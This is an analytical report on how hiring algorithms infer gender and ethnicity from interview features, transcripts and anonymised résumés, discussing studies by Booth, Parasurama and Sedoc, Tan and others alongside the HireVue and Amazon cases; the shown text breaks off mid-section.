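About 3,760 of the 5,653 verbal features remained, with roughly 8 of the 125 paraverbal features and none of the 250 visual ones, so the combined model was almost entirely a text model. Its AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.51, the accuracy gap between women and men fell from 0.09 to zero, and the ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.87. That rise equals about two of the 52 places.

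Accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.38. If ratings and predictions follow bell curves, the people in the top tenth of predicted ratings would have had actual ratings about 0.81 standard deviations above average with the original model and about 0.67 with the reduced one. Gender did not predict the ratings in the matched sample, so hiding it cannot explain the loss. The discarded features must have carried other information about the ratings. Removing any third of the words might have reduced accuracy, and the researchers did not compare their method with removing the same number at random.

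A simpler model in the same results, which uses all the words and ignores voices and faces, has an accuracy of 0.45 and a ratio of 0.87. It matches the reduced combined model on selection and ranks people better, but it has an accuracy gap of 0.04 and an AUROC of 0.73. Whether removing the remaining leakage is worth the lost accuracy depends on whether the training ratings are biased.

The AUROC of 0.51 may also understate how much the reduced features reveal about gender. Booth and colleagues used only random forests as probes, each trained on about 420 people and thousands of features, so the probes may have missed weak cues. The researchers also chose the features using test results from some of the same people on whom they later measured leakage, which tends to make the leakage look smaller.

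The 0.45 for voices and faces is no better than 0.5 as evidence that gender was removed, because a probe can be reliably wrong only if the data still contain information about gender. Here the low score is more likely a side effect of testing on a balanced sample. If a test group happens to contain more women, the training group must contain more men, and a probe that finds no other signal will tend to guess "man", which is wrong for most of the test group.

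Liff and colleagues took another approach with HireVue's text models, using a training procedure that penalises differences between groups' scores along with prediction errors and large weights. They report that this worked better on interview data than selectively removing features, citing *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity-Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (Rottman, Gardner and colleagues, 2023), which shares several authors with their own paper. One possible advantage is that the model can reduce a feature's weight, or offset it with another feature, without losing all of that feature's information. But the penalty acts on the scores, so a probe might still recover gender from the inputs.

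### Job seekers in several countries

*Grading video interviews with fairness considerations* (Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal, 2020) reported much more favourable results from voices and faces. The researchers worked for Aspiring Minds, owned by the assessment firm SHL. They collected 5,845 videos from 810 job seekers, about half of them in India and most of the others in the United Kingdom and the United States. At least five raters, from a pool chosen for its mix of gender and ethnicity, scored each video for positive emotion, confidence and engagement.

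For confidence and engagement, the researchers used a fairly simple model. Five psychologists first chose the facial movements that should matter for each trait, and the model could use only those and measurements of the voice. A neural network scored positive emotion. The scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.65 to 0.68, compared with 0.35 for voices and 0.16 for faces in the study by Booth and colleagues. Much of the difference is probably due to what was being predicted, since it is easier to judge from a face and a voice whether someone looks cheerful or sounds confident than whether they would be good at a job.

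Singhania and colleagues found only small differences between men and women in the size and direction of the models' errors. With roughly the bottom third of candidates rejected, women passed at 116% of the men's rate under the models and 117% under the human ratings. In this study, the models seem to have reproduced the raters' gender gap without widening it. Pass rates for the other ethnic groups ranged from 90% to 108% of the rate for white candidates.

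The lenient cutoff makes the gap look smaller, though. If women's and men's scores follow bell curves of equal width and two-thirds of candidates pass, a pass rate 16% higher for women corresponds to a difference in average scores of about 0.28 standard deviations. With the same difference, an employer who took only the top tenth would have an adverse impact ratio of about 0.6. So the contrast with the visual model's 0.52 may be largely due to where each team set the cutoff. Singhania and colleagues did not probe their features for gender, so the amount of leakage is unknown.

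The scores had correlations of between 0.10 and 0.52 with real interview outcomes at three companies in India and China. But interviewers may like the same mannerisms as the raters did, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with later job performance would be.

Booth and colleagues had no data on job performance. Their participants were not competing for a job, and the ratings correlated only weakly with tests of general mental ability (0.15) and verbal ability (0.22). Liff and colleagues had performance data from five organisations and found an average correlation of 0.24 between performance and HireVue's text-only scores. Without such data, an employer cannot tell how much the fall in accuracy from 0.46 to 0.38 would affect the quality of its hires. If the discarded features mainly reflected the research assistants' preferences, removing them might not make the hires worse.

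## HireVue without facial analysis: what voices and transcripts still reveal

Booth and colleagues found that words alone predicted the ratings of mock interviews almost as well as words, voices and faces together. HireVue reached a similar conclusion about its commercial assessments and announced in January 2021 that it would stop analysing faces in new scoring models. It now scores only the transcript, so the scoring model no longer receives the applicant's video or tone of voice. But the transcript still contains the applicant's choice of words, and the transcription software makes more mistakes with some groups of speakers than with others.

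### How HireVue came to drop facial analysis

In November 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, filed a complaint against HireVue with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the group accused the company of falsely denying that it used facial recognition and of using a secret algorithm to judge applicants by their appearance.

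While it still analysed faces, HireVue said in a statement that it studied people's expressions but did not use their faces to identify them. It said expressions were a very small percentage of the characteristics its model considered. The plaintiffs in *Deyerler v. HireVue Inc*, a later lawsuit in Illinois, alleged that expressions could make up 29% of a candidate's score. Both claims could be right, because a few heavily weighted characteristics can determine much of a score.

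HireVue also said that its model, unlike a human, never noticed age, gender or race. At most, this meant that nobody had given the model those attributes. The company's data scientists knew that video contains them. Zuloaga (2019), in *The Impact of First Impressions on Hiring*, described how HireVue had used its neural networks to predict the age, race, gender and attractiveness of people in a public collection of 15-second clips. The company then compared these predictions with ratings by human viewers, who had judged each person's personality and whether to invite that person to an interview. The viewers rated white and Asian people above Black people on every measure, and attractive people above everyone else.

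In *Industry leadership*, the January 2021 announcement, Zuloaga (2021) explained that HireVue dropped facial analysis because it added little value. He wrote that, for most jobs, visual features correlated with performance far less than other parts of the assessment, and that non-verbal data did not significantly improve predictions based on language. The announcement included no figures, but the claim is plausible given the results of Booth and colleagues.

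HireVue published an audit the same day by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), which it had hired. ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It had examined one ready-made assessment for early-career candidates, so its conclusion is weak evidence about assessments for other jobs or models built for particular employers. The audit is also not evidence that removing facial analysis made the scores fairer, because Zuloaga presented the two as separate matters.

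EPIC (2021) objected that HireVue would continue to analyse speech and intonation. HireVue says that in 2020 it began to phase out the models that allegedly analysed faces or voices, and that it had retired the last of them by February 2023 (Open Class Actions, *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement*, 2026).

That settlement concerns an Illinois law on biometric privacy. Three applicants dropped a federal case under the same law in January 2026, two months after a judge refused to dismiss it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026). In June, a state court gave preliminary approval to the $3.75 million settlement and scheduled a final hearing for October 28. HireVue denies that it collected biometric data covered by the law. The dispute is about consent, so the settlement does not resolve whether the scores were biased.

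### How much bias a transcript can pass on

HireVue's raters watch the videos, so an applicant's looks or voice can still affect the training ratings. Two or three raters score each answer on a five-level scale that describes the behaviour expected at each level. This probably leaves less room for first impressions than 15 seconds of video does, but it may not eliminate their influence.

Scoring the transcript alone, without the voice, could remove most of a bias like the raters' penalty against women in FairCVtest. Booth and colleagues' probe predicted gender with an AUROC of 0.99 from voices and 0.73 from words. Under the assumptions of the derivation for FairCVtest, and if the gender cues are normally distributed, vo
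ice features with that AUROC would pass on about 85% of the penalty. Words would pass on about 16%, or more if the probe missed some of the cues.

### What a voice reveals

Other systems do use the voice, including the one that Singhania and colleagues built. An engineer might hope to make such a system fair by removing pitch, which is the most obvious sign of gender. Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate. But a voice also has resonances, which depend on the length of the vocal tract, the passage from the vocal folds to the lips. In a neutral position, this passage behaves roughly like a tube that is closed at one end, and its resonances are

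F = (2n − 1) × c / 4L, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on

where c is the speed of sound and L is the length of the tube. Take c as 350 metres per second. A tract of 17 centimetres, a typical length for a man, has its first three resonances at about 515, 1,540 and 2,570 hertz. A tract of 14.5 centimetres, which is typical for a woman, has them at about 600, 1,810 and 3,020 hertz. All three are 17% higher. If software lowers a woman's pitch to 120 hertz and changes nothing else, the resonances still suggest a woman. They also affect the coefficients that summarise the voice's spectrum, so deleting the pitch columns leaves plenty of information about gender.

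Age changes the voice too. Women's pitch tends to fall over adult life, and older people often speak more slowly and less steadily. Accent is harder to isolate because it consists largely of how a speaker moves from one sound to the next, including which vowels they use, which syllables they stress and how long they hold them. A measurement averaged over a whole interview may miss much of this, but a neural network that processes the recording moment by moment can use it.

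Many systems represent a voice by a speaker embedding, which comes from a network trained to tell people apart. Gender, age and accent help with that task, so the network can learn to encode them even if nobody labels the training recordings by these attributes. The face embedding in FairCVtest leaked gender and ethnicity in the same way.

Voice anonymisation is meant to remove the speaker's identity from a recording while keeping the speech. A common design separates the recording into the sounds spoken, the rise and fall of the pitch, and a speaker embedding. It then replaces the embedding with an artificial speaker's and regenerates the speech. Developers usually test whether a program can still match two recordings of the same person. A system can pass this test and still reveal each speaker's gender, for example if it gives women artificial female voices and men artificial male ones.

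Converting every applicant's speech to the same artificial voice would go further by hiding the resonances and, if the software also adjusted it, the average pitch. Pauses, rhythm and pronunciation could survive, and the words would. An employer could remove those three vocal cues too by having a computer read each transcript aloud in one standard voice, but the audio would give a model no more information than the transcript.

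Anonymised voices might be more useful for the human raters whose scores train the model. Raters who heard every applicant in the same voice, without video, could not react to an applicant's own voice or face. They might still react to an accent, though. The anonymising software would also have to recognise the sounds correctly before it could reproduce them.

### When the transcript is wrong

In all the examples so far, a model treats people differently because the data reveal which group they belong to. A speech recogniser can harm a group without any such inference, simply by misunderstanding its members more often. The standard measure is the word error rate:

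word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words spoken

If an applicant says "I led a team of nine people" and the transcript reads "I let a team of people", the software has replaced one word and left out another. The error rate is two words out of seven, or 29%.

HireVue uses a speech recogniser from Rev.ai. In HireVue's own tests, its error rate averaged less than 10% for English in the United States, compared with 15% to 25% for competing services and roughly 5% to 10% for human transcribers. For white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, the rates were between 7% and 10%, compared with 15% to 30% for the competitors. HireVue also reports lower error rates than the competitors' for native and non-native speakers with various accents.

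These are a vendor's results, but they suggest that the choice of recogniser matters a great deal. They also don't rule out a difference between groups, since an error rate of 10% means over 40% more mistakes than one of 7%. HireVue gives "handle change very easily" as an example of a phrase that strongly affects its adaptability score. If errors occur independently, all four words are transcribed correctly 75% of the time at an error rate of 7%, 66% at 10% and 6% at 50%. The effect on a real score is probably smaller at the lower error rates, because the embedding reflects the whole answer and one wrong word may hardly change it.

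A transcription error rate of 50% is realistic for some applicants. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) cites research by Robin Zhao and colleagues in which several speech recognisers averaged that rate with deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, ten times worse than with other speakers. A model might treat the resulting text as a confused answer. HireVue excludes answers with audio problems or too few words from its training data. This is sensible for accuracy, but it may also mean that the model is rarely trained on garbled transcripts of good answers.

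The remedies for leakage do not help here, because hiding a speaker's deafness from the model would not restore the words missing from the transcript. Adding points to every deaf applicant's score could correct the average, but the model would still be poor at telling strong deaf applicants from weak ones. Better transcription would address both the low average and the model's difficulty telling these applicants apart.

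HireVue checks its scores for differences by gender, age, and race or ethnicity, so it could miss a problem that affects deaf people. Applicants can opt out of AI scoring and have recruiters rate the same recorded answers instead. This avoids transcription errors but lets the recruiter hear the applicant's voice.

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

The ACLU of Colorado filed a complaint in March 2025 on behalf of a woman it calls D.K. She is Pawnee and Deaf and speaks English with a deaf accent. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), she had worked for several tax seasons at Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, and had received performance bonuses. In 2024, she applied for promotion to seasonal manager, and Intuit asked her to record a HireVue interview.

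D.K. asked for a human captioner so she could follow the spoken questions. Intuit told her the software had subtitles, but she found no way to turn them on and had to rely on her browser's less accurate automatic captions. Intuit rejected her. She later received feedback to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

The ACLU argues that automatic speech recognition probably lowered D.K.'s score, but its complaint contains no transcript of her interview, no score and no test of HireVue's recogniser. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told the trade publication HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit" and that Intuit had not used a HireVue AI-based assessment. Intuit also denied the allegations and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If Friedman is right, HireVue's AI did not score D.K.'s answers and the argument about speech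 recognition does not apply to her interview, but the allegation about captions is unaffected.

The complaint also describes an earlier, more direct example of the problem. Intuit used software to measure how closely staff followed a script on customer calls. D.K. scored low, and she and her manager concluded that the software was failing to recognise her words. According to the ACLU, Intuit responded by moving her from calls to written chats, although customers had rated her well.

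The complaint went to the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The case page from D.K.'s lawyers at Public Justice, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, listed no ruling in November 2025, and neither agency appears to have announced one since. In October 2026, the ACLU (2026) asked California's civil rights agency to investigate another vendor, Criteria. That complaint mainly concerns an emotional intelligence test that resembles autism diagnostic tests, but it also warns that AI video interviews may work less well for disabled people, people with accents, and Black, Latine and Indigenous speakers.

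### Indian and British transcripts

Even an accurate transcript can put a group at a disadvantage if the model scores another group's way of speaking higher. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) tested this with recorded interviews from 99 job seekers in India and 95 in the United Kingdom and Ireland. They transcribed the recordings with OpenAI's Whisper and replaced names, cities and organisations with placeholders. They then instructed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to act as recruiters, without speculating about the candidate's identity, and to score each transcript from 1 to 5 for hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling.

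Both models scored the Indian transcripts lower than the British ones for hireability, positive impression and storytelling. Median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the British ones. For self-promotion, only GPT-4o's scores differed significantly between the two groups.

The paper's test statistics convert to an AUROC of about 0.76 for GPT-4o and 0.80 for Gemini. This is the chance that a randomly chosen British transcript got a higher hireability score than a randomly chosen Indian one, counting ties as half. If the scores followed bell curves, GPT-4o's gap would be about one standard deviation. An employer who accepted the top-scoring half of a pool with equal numbers from each group would then accept about 69% of the British applicants and 31% of the Indian ones, an adverse impact ratio of 0.45.

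It is unclear how much of this gap is bias. The researchers recruited the Indian participants at their own institution, and all were university students aged 18 to 23. The British participants came from Prolific, and half were 30 or older, so many probably had more work experience to describe. No human recruiters scored the transcripts for comparison. Whisper may also have made more mistakes with Indian accents, although the researchers checked 30% of the transcripts and found that most errors involved names.

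To test whether language explained the gap, Rao and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of country while controlling for word variety, sentence length, readability, and the use of hedging and assertive words. British transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher for hireability and 0.83 higher for storytelling. The regression did not include age, work experience or answer length, so these could account for some of the remaining difference.

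The researchers also suggest that the models penalise long sentences, which could disadvantage speakers of formal Indian English. Their figures do not support this, because they calculated reading ease partly from sentence length:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word

In the regression, hireability fell by 0.014 points for each extra word per sentence and by 0.016 for each extra point of reading ease. But adding one word to the average sentence also lowers reading ease by about one point, so the two effects almost cancel out. The same is true of the other three scores. The remaining association is with longer words, and hireability is about 0.14 points higher for each extra tenth of a syllable per word.

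In a separate experiment, Rao and colleagues put names back into 50 of the Indian transcripts. Each transcript appeared in eight versions, with names that suggested a man or a woman, North or South India, and an upper or lower caste. GPT-4o's scores did not differ significantly by region or caste. Scores for hireability and positive impression differed slightly by gender, but a follow-up test did not confirm these differences. An employer who checked only for reactions to names would have found little wrong with this model, despite the large gap between the Indian and British transcripts. But all eight versions had Indian names, so the experiment does not show whether a British name would have raised the score.

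## Gender in 709,000 résumés after names are removed

Amazon's abandoned résumé screener is the best-known case of hiring software that treated women differently even though gender was not an input. The company began the project in 2014, according to Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a Reuters report based on interviews with five people familiar with the work. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool rated each applicant from one to five stars.

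By 2015, Amazon had realised that its tool's ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés, and gave little weight to programming skills that most applicants shared. Amazon edited the models to treat the offending terms neutrally, but the models could still have discriminated in other ways.

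Dastin reports that the models learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, but does not say exactly what Amazon trained them to predict. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Gendered Language in Resumes and its Implications for Algorithmic Bias in Hiring*, write that the tool had learned from hiring data that men were more likely to get the job. That goes further than Dastin's Reuters report, and the difference matters because some models can penalise women even when women and men are hired at the same rate. Suppose that 800 men and 200 women apply, and the company hires 10% of each. Penalising the word "women's" would not help a model distinguish the 100 hires from the 900 rejections, because gender made no difference to an applicant's chance of being hired. But a model that scores how closely an applicant resembles the 100 hires will penalise the word, because 80 of them are men.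 The tool's bias may therefore have come from biased recruiters, or simply from having few women in the data.

It is also unclear how large the penalty was, or whether any woman lost a job because of it. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and Dastin's sources said Amazon shut the project down by early 2017, when the results were almost random. Because the tool worked so badly, it is poor evidence of how much a good model could learn about gender from a résumé.

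### Matching résumés by occupation

Parasurama and Sedoc measured how much gender information remains in résumés after names are removed. An HR analytics company gave them 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms, along with each applicant's gender, experience, degree, field of study and the job posting they answered.

A probe trained on all these résumés could predict gender well just by recognising occupations. If most of the network engineers were men, the word "router" would suggest a man. But employers compare applicants for the same job, so the researchers paired men and women with similar backgrounds. Each pair had the same degree and field, and their experience differed by no more than two years. To check that their skills were also similar, the researchers averaged the embeddings of the skills and job titles in each résumé and required a cosine similarity of at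 least 0.7 between the two averages, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. This produced 174,000 pairs, or 348,000 résumés.

The matching is approximate. Averages of many terms tend to be similar, so the 0.7 threshold may be easy to meet, and some differences in seniority and specialism probably remain.

The researchers then trained probes on the résumés, removing more of the text each time. The basic probe was a logistic regression on word frequencies, with less weight on words found in most résumés. The last column of the table compares only applicants who answered the same job posting.

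| Text | Probe | AUROC | AUROC within the same job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, before matching | Word frequencies | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Everything | Word frequencies | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Names and IDs removed | Word frequencies | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Gendered words also removed | Word frequencies | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Hobbies also removed | Word frequencies | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Hobbies also removed | Longformer | 0.80 | 0.79 |
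| Hobbies also removed | Word embeddings | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Hobbies also removed | Debiased word embeddings | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Removing names, email addresses, LinkedIn IDs and other links lowered the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.78. Removing 29 gendered words, such as "she", "waitress", "salesman" and "fraternity", lowered it to 0.75. Parasurama and Sedoc contrast these results with the marketing of Eightfold.ai, a talent search company that promoted its AI as a way of "anonymizing people in the hiring process".

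An AUROC of 0.85 is surprisingly low for a probe that had people's names. This is probably because it had to learn each name separately from the training résumés, and many names were too rare to learn. The names also make it hard to tell how much the applicants' occupations revealed about their gender. Matching lowered the AUROC by only 0.03, but the probe had the names before and after matching, and they may have made up for the lost information about occupations.

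The AUROC rose again when the researchers applied a stronger model to the remaining text. Longformer, a neural network that accounts for context and word order, reached 0.80. In a revised version of the paper, a similar network called BigBird reached 0.82. The résumés contained no more information than before, so the word-frequency probe must have missed some of it.

A screening model that could detect gender with an AUROC of 0.75 would reproduce about 19% of a penalty against women in its training data, by the calculation used earlier for HireVue's transcripts. At an AUROC of 0.82, it would reproduce about 31%. An employer who replaces a simple screening model with a better one, such as a large language model, could therefore get more biased results from the same résumés.

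### The words that give gender away

Some of the clues are obvious. In an interview about his research on applicants for technology jobs, Parasurama says that ballet as a hobby suggests a woman and wrestling suggests a man (Emory Goizueta Business School, *Should We Permit AI to Determine Gender and Race from Resumes*, 2024). Women also use more emotional words, such as "warmly" and "closely".

Less obvious clues include the word "married", which suggests a man, and references to children, which were among the strongest signs of one. Parasurama's explanation is that employers tend to see fathers as more responsible and mothers as less reliable, so mothers have a reason not to mention their children. Women were also much less likely to give their address, and an employer can hide that clue only by deleting the address from every résumé.

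Removing hobbies hardly changed the AUROC, probably because few people mention the most gendered ones. If 2% of women list ballet and no men do, a probe that uses only that word will have an AUROC of 0.51. But every applicant who lists ballet is a woman, and under the derivation for FairCVtest she would receive the full penalty. The AUROC is an average over all applicants, so it can be low even when the data reveal a few applicants' gender with certainty. The word "women's", which Amazon's system penalized, may likewise have appeared on few résumés but clearly identified those applicants as women.

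In *Professional Presentation and Projected Power*, Yang, Njoto and colleagues (2022) looked beyond the technology industry. They asked Americans in full-time work to submit a CV as if applying for a promotion, and collected 1,789 usable ones from 16 occupations. Women more often used verbs that imply the writer has little power, such as "assist", "learn" and "serve", even after the researchers controlled for occupation and length. Women's education sections were also 15% longer than men's on average.

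The researchers then trained classifiers to predict gender, using equal numbers of men and women from each occupation. They measured performance with the F1 score, which would be about 0.5 for random guesses. A logistic regression scored 0.66 on the full text, and the same after the researchers removed all names of people, places and organisations and retrained it. RoBERTa's score fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

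These results understate how useful removing names is. Yang and colleagues had told participants to leave out their own and their employers' names, so there were fewer names to remove. But the results confirm that a classifier can infer gender without names.

### Deleting words until the screening model suffers

Parasurama and Sedoc also tried deleting the terms that best predicted gender, whatever they were. After each round of deletions, they measured how much gender information remained and how well a screening model could predict which applicants the firms had called back. The screening model received the résumé and details of the job, such as its location and required skills.

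The first deletions lowered the AUROC for gender to about 0.7 without making the model worse at predicting callbacks. Further deletions made its predictions worse, and by the time the researchers had hidden gender completely, the model was useless. If the 0.7 is accurate, an employer could reduce the share of a penalty that gets through from 19% to about 12% without losing any predictive accuracy.

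It may not be accurate, however, because the researchers did not retrain the probe after each deletion. Suppose that "choir" and "singing" always appear together, in 30% of women's résumés and 10% of men's, and that a probe relies entirely on "choir". If the researchers delete "choir", the probe gives everyone the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. A retrained probe would use "singing" instead and reach 0.6. A screening model trained on the edited résumés could do the same, so the true leakage may be higher than 0.7. Booth and colleagues avoided this problem in their interview study by training a new probe after every round.

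Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, saw one clue replace another when they audited software that sorts academics' CVs. The clues were to applicants' quality, not their gender. They had used a language model to generate 300 CVs at four levels of quality, and it wrote longer ones for better applicants. When they generated a new set with a length limit, the correlation between length and quality fell from 0.86 to 0.40. Checking only length would have made the new set seem much harder to sort, but the correlation between quality and how often a CV mentioned the journals and conferences named in the job advertisement rose from 0.77 to 0.93.

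The accuracy side of the trade-off is also uncertain, because the firms' callback decisions may themselves be biased. If so, some of the accuracy lost to heavy deletion might be accuracy at reproducing that bias. Later job performance would be a better test, but the firms would have that data only for people they hired.

Less leakage does not always mean less bias. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) describes a model that predicted people's occupations from their biographies. Deleting explicitly gendered words lowered a probe's accuracy at predicting gender from 90.7% to 68.8%. Balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data removed less of the gender information but reduced bias more. The association between gender and occupation was weaker in the balanced data, so the model had less of it to learn.

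### Why debiased word embeddings made almost no difference

An engineer can edit the embeddings of words instead of deleting the words. Parasurama and Sedoc tested this with Word2Vec, which gives each word 300 numbers based on the words that appear near it in news articles. Words with similar meanings get similar numbers. They averaged these numbers over each résumé and trained a logistic regression on the averages. Its AUROC was 0.68, lower than the 0.75 for word frequencies, probably because averaging hides differences between individual words.

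Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, had found that these embeddings contain gender stereotypes, including the one in their title. To remove them, they took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", and calculated the direction g that best captured the differences within the pairs. They then removed this direction from every word w that should be neutral:

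w′ = w − (w · g) g

Here w · g measures how far the word lies along the gender direction. The researchers then rescaled each word's vector to a standard length and adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" was equally close to both.

Debiasing lowered the AUROC only from 0.68 to 0.67. It removes one of 300 directions, and the others can still carry information about gender. Suppose the embedding of "ballet" has a component of 0.4 for its association with women and 0.9 for its association with dance. Debiasing removes only the association with women. If more women than men mention dance in their résumés, a probe can still use the dance component to predict gender.

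Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also affect the relationships between neutral words. In the original embedding, "receptionist" was among the five occupations most closely associated with softball rather than football. After debiasing, "receptionist" dropped out of the top five and "infielder" entered, so the method weakened some indirect stereotypes.

Many other gender associations survived debiasing, as Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They took the 5,000 words most strongly associated with men or women before debiasing and trained a classifier on the debiased embeddings of 1,000 of them. The classifier correctly identified the original association of 89% of the other 4,000, compared with 98% with the original embeddings.

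In résumés, Parasurama and Sedoc found that a word's position along the embedding's gender direction explained less than 4% of the variation in how well it predicted an applicant's gender. For example, Parasurama expected an algorithm to class "married" as feminine in most contexts, but on these résumés the word predicted a male applicant. Removing stereotypes from the embedding does not stop a probe from learning which words men and women in a particular applicant pool use. More recent concept-erasure methods look for the directions that predict the attribute in the data at hand, so they do not depend on a list of word pairs.

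### Which clues an employer needs

Employers can remove some clues to gender without losing much useful information. If they delete "women's" from "women's chess club captain", the résumé still shows that the applicant captained a chess club. Deleting the name of a women's college loses more, because the name may also indicate the quality of the applicant's education. Replacing it with the degree and subject would hide the gender but still lose some of that information.

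Verbs are harder to judge. "Executed" may be mostly a matter of style, since another engineer could describe the same work as "completed". But "supervise", one of the words that best predicted a male author in the study by Yang and colleagues, describes experience that matters for a management job. They point out that women in their sample tended to have lower-ranking jobs than men in the same occupation, so some differences in wording reflect differences in the work. If women had fewer chances to supervise because earlier employers passed them over, a model that rewards the word carries that disadvantage into the next job. An employer might still reasonably want someone who has managed people before.

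A clue that helps a model make predictions is not necessarily relevant to the job. The word "women's" may have helped Amazon's models predict something in the company's records, but it is irrelevant to whether someone can write software. To judge whether a clue is relevant, an employer has to start from what the job requires and then look for evidence that the clue indicates it.

The people who build hiring software make many of the decisions about what to remove. The CV sorter that Mohammadi and colleagues audited removes names and contact details but keeps the names of institutions, because its developers consider them relevant to academic jobs. In the audit, swapping applicants' names on artificial CVs changed scores by about 0.6 points out of 100 on average, and hiding the institutions changed them by about twice as much. The institutions were invented, so the names of famous universities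 could affect scores more.

Mohammadi and colleagues also found that the removal was incomplete. It caught 88% of phone numbers and, at first, 92% of surnames. It missed the whole name when there was a middle initial, as in "Ada K. Lovelace". Fixing this raised the figure for surnames to 97%.

Researchers make similar decisions when they measure leakage. Parasurama and Sedoc matched men and women on experience, and so treated experience as a legitimate difference between applicants. A researcher who thinks that counting years of experience unfairly penalises mothers for career breaks could leave it out of the matching, and would probably find more leakage in the same résumés.

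Parasurama concludes in the Emory Goizueta Business School interview that an algorithm cannot be blinded to gender, and that employers should take demographics into account and monitor outcomes. He and Sedoc note in their paper that employers can do this and also delete gendered words. Amazon describes a similar policy in an undated account of its newer hiring tools. For some jobs, machine learning now moves certain applicants forward without waiting for a recruiter to read their résumés, and recruiters review the rest. The company says it checks whether outcomes are comparable across gender and race, but it gives no selection rates.

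## Language models reading anonymised résumés in Singapore, Sydney and Germany

Parasurama and Sedoc had to train their probes on thousands of résumés before they could predict gender. A large language model may need no such training, because it has already learned from general text that silat is a Malay martial art and Bharatanatyam is an Indian dance. An employer can give it a job description and a résumé and ask for a score. The networks in FairCVtest copied a penalty from past ratings, but here the employer supplies none, so any penalty must come from how the developer trained the model.

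In experiments published in 2026, language models often recognised an applicant's ethnic background from a résumé without a name. Whether this affected the outcome differed between the Singapore and Sydney résumés. An experiment in Germany found that a language model can also add clues to gender when it writes a résumé.

### What each marker reveals

For *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues collected 100 Singapore job descriptions from 20 occupations and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a nameless résumé for each. They then made 40 versions of each by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The versions represented men and women from four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian), with five versions for each combination of gender and ethnicity. With the unmarked originals, this made 4,100 résumés.

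One version for a Malay man lists English and Malay, silat, crowd control at Friday prayers, and gym workouts. One for a Chinese woman lists English and Mandarin, the Girl Guides, befriending people at an elderly day-care centre, and baking pastries. The work history and education are the same in every version, so college names cannot reveal a candidate's ethnicity or gender.

The researchers asked language models to identify each applicant's gender and ethnicity, and measured their success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each group. Precision is the share of résumés given a group's label that belong to that group, and recall is the share of the group's résumés that receive the label.

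F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The models that Tan and colleagues tested scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. These are F1 scores averaged across groups, so 1 means that the model identified everyone correctly. If a set contains 25 Malay résumés and a model labels 20 résumés as Malay, 15 of them correctly, its precision for that group is 15/20 = 0.75, its recall is 15/25 = 0.60, and its F1 is 0.67.

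The researchers then removed one kind of marker at a time. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Markers in the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |

The model could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from just the languages listed on a résumé, but not gender. It needed activities, volunteering and hobbies to predict gender, and each made its predictions more accurate.

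The researchers always removed languages last, so the models never saw a résumé that mentioned hobbies but not languages. As Chen and Xiao (2026) point out in *Beyond the Name*, the experiment cannot show whether deleting only the languages would hide an applicant's ethnicity. The order also affects the gender figures. Activities may seem more revealing than hobbies only because the researchers added them before hobbies, when there was more left to learn about the applicant's gender.

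People could also infer applicants' ethnicity and gender from the markers. Tan and colleagues showed some of the résumés to 32 professionals in Singapore, most of them Chinese, who scored 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender when all four markers were visible. A recruiter would usually have known both, even with the names removed.

### Which applicants the models preferred in Singapore

To see whether the markers affected decisions, Tan and colleagues asked 18 models to compare each marked résumé with the unmarked original for the same job. The models could declare a tie, which counted as half a win. Each model made every comparison twice, with the order of the résumés reversed the second time. A model that ignored the markers would give every group a win rate of 50%.

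Instead, the marked résumés won about 60% of the time. The extra section seems to have helped regardless of whom it described, but some versions helped more than others. The win rates below combine figures that the researchers report separately for three types of occupation. The last column shows how many of each group's ten versions include an activity with a leadership position, such as captain, sergeant or president.

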